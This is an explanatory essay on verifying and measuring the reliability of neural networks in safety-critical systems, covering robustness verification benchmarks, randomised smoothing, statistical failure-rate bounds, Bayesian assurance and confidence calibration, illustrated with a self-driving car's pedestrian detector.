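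Since the inputs are physical quantities, engineers could write properties about them. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching. The property covers a continuous range of encounters, including ones no tester has tried. Reluplex proved many of the properties, though some proofs took days and some runs never finished.

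The same networks are now a standard benchmark at VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers that began in 2020. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Verification is therefore practical for networks of this size. But the ten properties are far from a complete description of good advice, and a network that satisfied them all could still give bad advice in encounters that none of them covers.

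### Adversarial examples and local robustness

Nobody can write such properties in terms of pixels, so for images researchers mostly verify a narrower property. It comes from the study of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that change a network's answer. The alterations are often too small for a person to notice. To find one, an attacker repeats the calculation from training but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

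A network is locally robust at image *x* if no such alteration of a given size exists:

```
for every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε:
    f(x′) = f(x)
```

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 lets each value change by up to one brightness step. A failed attack does not prove robustness, because it may have missed an input that causes an error, so a verifier has to cover the whole region.

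The table gives the 2026 results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on six of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues report.

| Network | Property | Cases | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | Ten properties of the turn advice | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | Same label when between one and all 150,528 input values change slightly | 18 | 18 | 0 |
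| Two CIFAR-100 image classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | Same label under small pixel changes | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Two small vision transformers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Same label with ε = 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same label when pixel values change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps | 45 | 0 | 36 |
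| Reduced YOLO object detector for 52 × 52 images | At least one box still detects the same object | 72 | 66 | 0 |

The images behind these success rates were not chosen at random. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude images that a simple method could already verify, and the transformer benchmark also excludes images for which an attack succeeded. Even so, parameter count alone no longer determines what a verifier can handle. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that such methods were limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of inputs that could change. The VGG16 results show that this is no longer a strict rule, although they cover only 18 cases. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundredth the size of VGG16, yet the tool proved nothing about them.

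*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same tool settled 2,575 cases in 16 main benchmarks. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases in 24, but the benchmarks had changed, so the increase does not measure progress.

The YOLO benchmark is closest to the running example. A proof on this benchmark shows that no permitted change to the image can make the detector lose the object completely. But the images are tiny, and the benchmark's makers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one.

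Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and on which a verifier has proved it locally robust. One network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, had an ordinary accuracy of 83.54 percent and a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent at ε = 2/255. For a similar network trained for ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.19 and 35.49 percent. Across six such networks, the verifier failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each.

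### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the weights at all. They start from any classifier *f* and build a new one, *g*. To classify an image, *g* makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs *f* on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. Let *p_A* be the probability of that answer and *p_B* the probability of the runner-up. Then *g* gives the same answer for every image within distance *R*:

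```
R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]
```

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

The guarantee holds because moving the image by a distance *d* moves the cloud of noisy copies by *d*, and the old and new clouds overlap. For any *f*, the probability of the top answer cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). With only two answers, the top one keeps its majority as long as *d* is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), which matches the formula when *p_B* = 1 − *p_A*.

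If σ = 0.25 and *p_A* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.58. Within that radius, an attacker who spread the change evenly over a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels could alter each of its 1.8 million values by about 0.0004, or a ninth of a brightness step. An attacker who changed only a few pixels could alter each of them much more.

This method works for networks of any size, but the guarantee is for *g*, not the original network. It is also statistical, because nobody can calculate *p_A* exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1 percent chance of issuing a wrong certificate. On ImageNet they certified 49 percent accuracy at a radius of 0.5. A car that must process many frames a second could not run its network 100,000 times on each.

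### Errors in the proof itself

A verifier is also software and may have bugs. The organisers of the 2026 competition recorded at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955 of these, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none in the main track, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

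The competition can catch a false proof only if somebody has a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, 77 more than the overall winner. ACT may be better at transformers, but the benchmark's makers had removed most images with adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. A better solution is for verifiers to produce proofs that a small, separate program can check, which the organisers name as a longer-term goal.

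Computer arithmetic causes a different kind of error. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas networks run on numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic,

```
(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1
```

A graphics processor may add the terms of a weighted sum in a different order than the verifier assumed. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, violating a property on one machine but not on another. The 2026 competition therefore checks counterexamples in one fixed software environment, which makes the verdicts reproducible but does not establish what the network would do on other hardware.

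A verifier can solve this problem by widening every range by the largest possible rounding error. The makers of PyRAT, the third-placed tool, say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. Rounding errors are also usually small, so developers can ask for proofs with a safety margin.

### Small regions and wrong answers

Even a correct robustness proof covers very little of what a car's camera records. If a pedestrian takes half a step to the left, many pixels change by far more than one brightness step, so the next frame falls outside the region that the first frame's proof covers.

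Some researchers have chosen regions that correspond to physical changes. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the region contains the images a camera could record after moving or turning slightly. The winning tool proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre and the rotations around 0.00025 degrees, much smaller than those caused by a car's vibration.

Robustness also does not imply correctness. If a network mistakes a woman with a large umbrella for a bush, a proof of local robustness guarantees that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. A network that answered "pedestrian" to everything would be perfectly robust. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correctly classified images, but that requires labels, which images encountered on the road don't have. A larger ε is not always better either, because a large enough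 region contains images for which the correct answer is different.

Local robustness is still useful evidence because it rules out one cause of failure, the kind Pei and colleagues found with their darker road scene. A developer who can prove robustness for most of a varied test set has more reason to trust the results on that set. The proofs do not show how often the network is wrong about scenes unlike any in the test set.

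### Replacing the camera with a model

Another way to get beyond small regions is to verify the network together with a model of what produces its inputs. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network generates each image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, so the combined system has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Several tools settled all 60 cases and proved 59 of them. Each proof covers a range of positions and headings.

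The proofs assume that the generator produces the images the real camera would record, so they do not cover wet tarmac if the generator never draws it. The tools proved 68 of 80 cases in a benchmark on the stability of a small flying drone, but those proofs involve a similar assumption. The benchmark models the drone's physics with a trained network that approximates the equations of motion.

### Guaranteed safe AI

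Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned proof relative to a model into a general proposal for AI safety. A system would need

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a proven bound on the probability that it does not.

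The proposal covers systems far more capable than a pedestrian detector, but the braking system illustrates how it would work. The specification is that the car stops before it reaches a stationary pedestrian. The assumptions in the world model might be that the car can always decelerate at 4 m/s² or more, and that the perception software detects every pedestrian and overestimates the distance by at most 2 metres. At 15 m/s, the stopping distance is at most 35.6 metres. If the system brakes as soon as the measured distance falls to 37.6 metres, the true distance is at least 35.6 metres, so arithmetic is enough to prove that the car meets the specification under these assumptions.

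Rueß and Burton state the goal for emergency braking in a similar form. *S* is again the set of safe situations, and *EB(S)* contains the states that the car can reach from them when emergency braking takes over. The system is safe if

```
EB(S) ⊆ S
```

They make this conditional on somebody being able to identify *S*, and list uncertainty about such safe sets among the main difficulties.

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object to the same step. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, while people want guarantees about the physical world, and that nobody has models and measurements complete enough to connect the two. In the braking example, ice makes the assumption about deceleration false. The assumption that the network detects every pedestrian is worse because nobody can prove it, so the proposal has moved the problem from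 the network to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model need not describe everything, provided it is cautious, though they do not claim that anyone can prove it correct. For example, a model that permits any deceleration between 4 and 9 m/s² does not have to predict the exact value. The model can include uncertainty explicitly, and engineers can read it and argue about it, which they cannot do with millions of weights. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe fallback when they diverge. In some uses, the model has to cover much less of the world, such as when an AI system writes a program and a separate checker verifies the proof that comes with it.

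This reply works well for assumptions like the one about deceleration, which engineers can measure and bound. It works less well for gaps that nobody has thought of. The overall guarantee is limited by

```
P(harm)  ≤  P(the model is wrong)  +  P(harm, given that the model is right)
```

If engineers think there is a 1 percent chance that their model leaves out something important, then proving that the last term is 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶ hardly changes the total. The proof still helps them see which assumptions to investigate. For the camera network, the most important assumption is how often the network misses a pedestrian. Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose estimating the network's failure rate from data to establish statistical guarantees for it, then using those to derive guarantees for the whole system.

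## Measuring how often the predictor is wrong

Developers can measure the camera network's error rate on a test set instead of assuming that the network detects every pedestrian. They then have to work out how high the true error rate could still be, and what that rate means for an hour of driving.

### A test without errors

Suppose the network makes no errors on 10,000 test images. Let *p* be the unknown probability of an error on a randomly chosen image. If the images are independent of one another, the probability of getting through *n* of them without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developers look for the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5 percent of the time:

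```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05      so      p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  −ln(0.05)/n  ≈  3/n
```

If the predictor makes no errors on *n* test images, the developers can claim with 95 percent confidence that its true error rate is at most about 3/*n*, or 0.0003 per image for 10,000 images. If the true rate were any higher, an error-free test would occur less than one time in 20. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and five errors raise it to about 10.5/*n*.

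Integrity targets for continuously operating systems are rates per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the conversion for a program that processes *K* inputs an hour:

```
P(at least one error in t hours)  =  1 − (1 − p)^(K·t)  ≈  1 − e^(−K·t·p)
```

At ten images a second, *K* is 36,000. An error rate of 0.0003 per image means about 11 errors an hour, and only one hour in 50,000 would be free of errors. The network's actual error rate may be far lower, but a test on 10,000 images is too small to show it.

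### From errors to dangerous errors

Most of those 11 errors would do no harm. Suppose that in an average hour of city driving, there is a pedestrian in the car's path and close enough to matter for 30 seconds. That is 300 images, so at 0.0003 each the network would miss a pedestrian about once in 11 hours when it counts. (For this calculation, all 10,000 test images must contain pedestrians. False alarms can happen at any time and need a separate test.)

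The car also has software that tracks people from one image to the next and can bridge a short gap. Suppose a miss is dangerous only if it lasts for five images in a row. If misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.0003⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the problem would be solved. But a dark coat is still dark a tenth of a second later. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, therefore use a second unknown, the probability that the next execution fails when the last one did. If this is 0.9, the probability that an image and the next four are all misses is

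```
0.0003 × 0.9⁴  ≈  0.0002
```

Tracking then removes only a third of the misses. This result depends on the 0.9, which developers can estimate only from video, not from a set of unrelated photographs.

Correlation between images also weakens the test. If the 10,000 images come from 200 video clips, and the network tends to do well or badly on a whole clip, the developers have closer to 200 independent tests than 10,000. Their bound is then 3/200, or 1.5 percent of clips.

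### Generalisation bounds

Pedestrian detectors usually make some errors on their test set, so developers also need a bound for that case. A generalisation bound limits the difference between the error rate on a sample and the error rate on new inputs from the same source. For a held-out test set, the standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality:

```
P( |test error − true error| ≥ t )  ≤  2·e^(−2nt²)
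```

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives *t* = √(ln 40 / 2*n*), which is about 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 images. A network with 2 percent errors on the test set therefore has a true error rate between about 0.6 and 3.4 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Halving this margin takes four times as many images. If the network makes no errors on the 10,000 images, Hoeffding's bound is about 45 times as large as 3/*n*, because it must also hold for error rates near 50 percent, where test results vary most.

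The bound assumes that the developers chose the network without looking at the test set. If they try 1,000 networks on the same images and keep the best, its score may be partly luck. They can correct for this by multiplying the right-hand side by 1,000, which widens the margin to 2.3 points.

If developers skipped the test set and applied the same correction to the training images, the correction would have to cover every network that the weights could represent, because training selects one of them. A million weights of 32 bits each allow 2^32,000,000 possible networks. For a million training images, the formula gives a margin of about 330 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 110 billion images.

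The bound is loose because it allows for every possible setting of the weights, including many that training would never reach. Tighter methods count likely networks more heavily, and for some networks they produce bounds below 100 percent, though these are still far above what a braking system needs. European aviation guidance asks applicants for generalisation bounds, but for a finished network, a fresh test set normally gives a much better bound.

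### How often each situation occurs

All these formulas concern a randomly chosen image, so it matters where the images come from. The operational profile is the probability with which each possible input occurs in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use it to define the probability of misclassification per random input:

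```
pmi  =  sum over inputs x of:   Op(x) · [ 1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0 ]
```

Here *Op(x)* is the probability that *x* is the next input. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the network's error rate is equivalent to the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, so developers can relate it to the conventional standards.

A test set gives the wrong error rate if its mix of conditions differs from the mix on the road. Suppose the network misses 0.01 percent of pedestrians in daylight and 1 percent at dusk. If dusk makes up 1 percent of the test images but 10 percent of the driving, the measured miss rate is 0.02 percent, while the rate on the road is 0.11 percent, more than five times as high.

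Developers who know the operational profile can reweight their results, but reweighting can't make up for missing images. If the predictor makes no errors on 100 dusk images, its miss rate at dusk might still be 3 percent. If dusk accounts for 10 percent of driving, it alone could then contribute 0.3 percent to the overall miss rate, which is ten times the bound that the developers calculated from all 10,000 images.

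### A billion hours

The target rate for catastrophic failures in aviation is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The rule of three (3/*n*) applies to hours as well as images, so demonstrating this rate takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli instead consider a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before its first failure. Engineers running 10,000 copies in parallel would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

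Testers can run a network on recorded images faster than real time. But three billion hours at ten images a second is about 10¹⁴ images, and as Butler and Finelli note, somebody also has to determine whether each answer is correct. Cars can accumulate hours faster than aircraft because there are so many more of them. A million cars driving two hours a day would accumulate three billion hours in just over four years, but they would all have to run the same software throughout, and the evidence would arrive only after they were on the road.

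Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit by Bayesian inference. This method starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what an assessor believes about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. For an assessor who starts out knowing nothing, the probability that a program survives another *t* hours after *t₀* hours without a failure is

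```
t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of another million. The assessor must already have seen a billion failure-free hours for there to be an even chance of a billion more.

Reliability growth models are an attempt to measure reliability with less testing. Developers test a program, fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 with one fault removed to 0.0008 with six removed. From this trend, they calculated that the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last of these would take 340,000 years on average, because the remaining faults rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which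 about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

Fixing a fault also weakens the earlier evidence, since the fix may introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. The problem is more severe for a network, because the fix is usually retraining, which can change every weight. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires that a reliability claim about one version of the software be based on tests of that same version.

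All of this also applies to conventional software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, even though the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Evidence from driving

Road deaths are common enough to make the calculation look more hopeful. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive

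```
3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)  ≈  275 million miles
```

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If deaths do occur and researchers want to estimate their rate to within 20 percent, they need about 96 of them. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Less severe crashes are more frequent, so researchers can draw conclusions from far fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis in several American cities up to January 2025 with those of human drivers, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer reported-injury crashes with other vehicles (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent).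 Injury crashes involving pedestrians were also significantly rarer.

This study is good evidence about injuries, but it has some weaknesses. Waymo's own researchers did it, using mileage the company supplied. The human baseline is uncertain because many minor crashes go unreported and their number has to be estimated. Waymo also updated its software during the study period, so the result describes a series of versions.

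The study gives much less information about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a record with no deaths would be unsurprising for an average driver. The figures measure what the whole car did after its other sensors and software had compensated, so they don't show how often Waymo's networks mispredict.

### Software that may be perfect

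Strigini (2025) recalls in workshop slides that Bev Littlewood began asking Airbus in the 1980s why anyone believes that conventional aircraft software fails as rarely as 10⁻⁹ per hour, if nobody can test to that level. The company's sales talk for its computerised flight controls presented the required 10⁻⁹ probability of catastrophic failure as a fact, and Littlewood asked how Airbus knew it had met the requirement.

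Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, answer that reviews and proofs do not measure a failure rate directly. They give people confidence that faults are rare, from which people infer that failures will be rare too. In the simplest case, this confidence is a probability that the program has no relevant faults at all:

```
P(failure)  =  P(faults present) · P(failure, given faults)
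```

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) call a program "possibly perfect" if it has some chance of never suffering a critical failure. Perfection in this sense is weaker than correctness, because a perfect program may violate a detailed requirement if this never causes a critical failure.

The benefit is that a fault-free program never fails, however long it is used. Suppose a shutdown system will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90 percent sure that it handles all of them, engineers could show that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands, which would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that a 90 percent probability of having no faults gives the same assurance without any tests.

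Few regulators would be satisfied with that alone, because the remaining 10 percent might hide a program that fails constantly. Modest testing deals with this possibility. Let *P* be the initial probability of no faults, and let *q* be the failure probability per demand if there are faults. After a number of past demands without failure, the probability of getting through a number of future ones is

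```
R  =  [ P + (1 − P)·(1 − q)^(past + future) ]  /  [ P + (1 − P)·(1 − q)^past ]
```

Nobody knows *q*, so Strigini and Povyakalo use whichever value makes *R* smallest. A large *q* would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and a tiny *q* would cause hardly any in future, so the worst value lies in between. They illustrate the formula with a fleet of cars that has run for a year without a failure. The table extends their example to other values of *P* and to a longer period, for a fleet of constant size.

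| Initial probability of no faults | Worst-case chance of no failure in the next year | In the next ten years | In the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 16% | 10% |
| 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

A learned pedestrian detector belongs in the last row. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that any machine-learning model for a real-world application could even be possibly perfect, because its failures are too easy to find. Developers whose network has missed pedestrians on its own test set know that its probability of perfection is zero. The whole car might still be free of critical failures if other components caught every miss, but the developers would have to argue for that separately. For the network that imitates the stopping-distance formula, by contrast, a proof of accuracy over the whole speed range could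 support a high value of *P*.

A possibly perfect component can also back up one that is unlikely to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby developed their argument after Littlewood's work on the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The plant has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults, so it was instead required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

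If two such channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, engineers cannot multiply the figures and claim one in a million. Some demands are harder than others, and a demand that defeats one channel is more likely to defeat the other. But whether the simple channel is imperfect is a fact about its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. Given the two probabilities, engineers can therefore multiply them:

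```
P(both channels fail on a demand)  ≤  P(complex channel fails) · P(simple channel is imperfect)
```

With values of 1/1,000 and 1/100, the bound is 1/100,000. A learned predictor could serve as the complex channel but not the simple one.

### Starting from partial beliefs

Even when a network has no chance of being perfect, assessors can use other prior knowledge about it, such as good results from earlier versions or in simulation. Bayesian inference normally requires them to turn this knowledge into a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that this is dangerous when there are few or no failures to learn from, because the conclusion then depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessors made up.

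Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief. An assessor might be willing to state a probability *θ* that the failure rate is at most *ε*, and nothing more. Infinitely many priors are consistent with this statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer after the tests. Suppose the assessor wants to show that the rate is at most *p*, where *p* is larger than *ε*, and the tests produce no failures. The worst prior puts all of *θ* exactly at *ε* and the rest just above *p*, where the tests have the hardest time ruling it out. The resulting confidence is

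```
θ·(1 − ε)ⁿ  /  [ θ·(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)·(1 − p)ⁿ ]
```

Here *p* is the human death rate per mile and *ε* is a tenth of it. An assessor who begins 90 percent sure that the car is ten times safer than a human needs about 76 million miles without a death to be 95 percent sure that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who begins 50 percent sure needs 300 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock's figure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* similarly finds that relatively high prior confidence could make the required mileage feasible.

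The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the assessor's 90 percent confidence before the first test mile, which the assessor has to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who relies on the record of a development method. If all *n* earlier products of the method succeeded, and the assessor knew nothing beforehand, the probability that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten earlier successes would justify about 92 percent. But each success here is a car that was ten times safer than a human driver, and a developer would need billions of miles to establish that for even one car.

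Assessors also can't assume that a prior that looks pessimistic will give a cautious result. Strigini and Povyakalo show that a prior under which a faulty program fails almost every time produces an optimistic result, because a few tests without failures are enough to rule out the faults. The most cautious prior depends on the question and the test results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to tests with some failures, which are more realistic for cars than for nuclear shutdown systems.

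### Estimating reliability from small regions

Dong and colleagues try to get more information from each test image by combining the operational profile with evidence of local robustness. They

1. divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer;
2. estimate from data how likely the next input is to fall in each cell;
3. sample random inputs from each cell and count how often the network gives the wrong answer;
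4. multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products.

They demonstrate the method on a network that classifies points in a square. With 62,500 cells, the estimated error probability was 0.49 percent, and the upper confidence bound was almost identical. The network's error rate on the test set was 1.8 percent.

This gap is a reason for caution. The method assumes that the dataset follows the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test error estimates the same probability as the method, yet it is nearly four times the method's estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the network's robustness, but it could also come from how the method handles cells with no labelled data. There are many such cells, and the method takes the network's majority answer in each as correct. If the network is wrong throughout one of these cells, the method counts no errors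 there.

The narrow confidence bound is also doubtful. The published formula gives this bound only if the figure labelled as a variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88 percent.

The space of possible images has too many cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues compress images to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile in this smaller space and test a random selection of regions around the reconstructed images. On CIFAR-10, training against adversarial examples raised the network's test error from 8.5 to 16.3 percent but reduced its estimated error probability. The estimate covers images with small random alterations, which the adversarially trained network handles better. Whether that makes it more reliable in use depends on how closely those alterations resemble what a camera records. For a small ground robot that recognises traffic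 signs, the same kind of training reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81 and worsened the reliability estimate.

Despite these problems, the method has a practical advantage over a single accuracy figure because it identifies the regions that contribute most to the total, so developers know where to collect more data. It also lists its seven assumptions explicitly, which lets an assessor challenge them individually.

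### When the rate stops applying

A measured failure rate applies only to one network in one operational profile, and both can change while the braking rule stays the same. If electric scooters become popular after the test, the car will encounter people who move at 25 km/h while standing upright, and the old test set contains few of them. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in use and those in training and testing. Developers can collect new images and estimate the rate again, but until they do, the old bound may be wrong by an unknown amount.

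An attacker can make the calculated failure rate even less reliable. The operational profile gives a low weight to inputs that rarely occur by chance, so an image that causes a misprediction may add almost nothing to the network's failure rate. But an attacker who finds such an image can print it on a poster beside a crossing, so that every passing car encounters it. The network's average error rate does not limit how often it then fails. To defend against attackers, developers need evidence about the worst inputs an attacker could produce, and robustness proofs provide this only for very small alterations.

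## What a confidence value is and when it misleads

A failure rate describes a network's average performance over many images, while a confidence value applies to a single output. The car might therefore be able to use the value to identify a doubtful box, depending on how the network calculates it.

### From scores to a number

Consider a network that sorts image patches into pedestrians, cyclists and background. Its last layer computes a score for each class, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

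```
softmax value of class k  =  e^(score k)  /  [ e^(score 1) + ... + e^(score K) ]
```

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. "Pedestrian" therefore gets 7.39/11.11 = 0.665, and this largest value is the network's confidence value. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises it to 0.867, although the image and the prediction stay the same. The confidence value depends on the scale of the scores as well as on the evidence in the image.

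A detector that looks only for pedestrians can compute a single score *z* for each box and convert it to a confidence value with 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is softmax with scores *z* and 0. This value also depends on the scale of the score, so doubling *z* from 1 to 2 raises the confidence from 0.73 to 0.88.

Training affects the scale of the scores. The usual loss for a classifier is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the softmax value of the correct class. A correct answer has a loss of 0.41 when *p* is 0.665 and 0.14 when *p* is 0.867. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can therefore keep lowering the loss by making the scores larger. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues use this in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) to explain why many networks of the time were overconfident. When they trained one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories,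 its test error fell from 29 to 27 percent during a phase in which its probabilities became less accurate.

### Measuring calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its confidence values agree with its accuracy:

```
P( the prediction is right, given a confidence value of p )  =  p,   for every p from 0 to 1
```

No finite test can check this for every *p*, so researchers group predictions with similar confidence values into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Here is an invented example with 1,000 boxes:

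| Average confidence | Boxes | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.030 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.065. The largest gap, 0.10, is the maximum calibration error, a measure Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk applications. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) caution in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that ECE estimates can be strongly biased and that researchers use many versions of the measure, so figures from different studies are not always comparable.

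A low ECE also doesn't make confidence values useful. In the example, 78.5 percent of the boxes are correct, so a detector that attached 0.785 to every box would have an ECE of zero, but its values would not help the car tell correct boxes from incorrect ones. For this reason, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) also reports the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). If every box has its bin's average confidence, the mean squared difference is 0.152 for the detector in the table and 0.169, which is worse, for the detector with constant values.

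Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct confidence values. Developers divide all the scores by a number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the *T* that gives the lowest loss on labelled images not used for training. With *T* = 2, the scores 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence value falls from 0.867 to 0.665. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

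In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53 to 1.26 percent. A method with thousands of adjustable parameters raised the ECE to 25.49 percent because it overfitted the small set of labelled images. Apparently most of the overconfidence came from scores that were too large overall, which a single number can correct. But temperature scaling assumes that the images in use resemble those on which the developers chose *T*, so a temperature chosen on daylight images may be wrong for images taken at dusk.

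### Noisy inputs and missing data

In the earlier example, the dark blur 60 metres away is a pedestrian in 70 percent of the scenes that could produce it. This uncertainty, which researchers call aleatoric, comes from the input, so more training images would not remove it. Sensors add to it. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare in camera images and manhole covers that cause spurious radar reflections.

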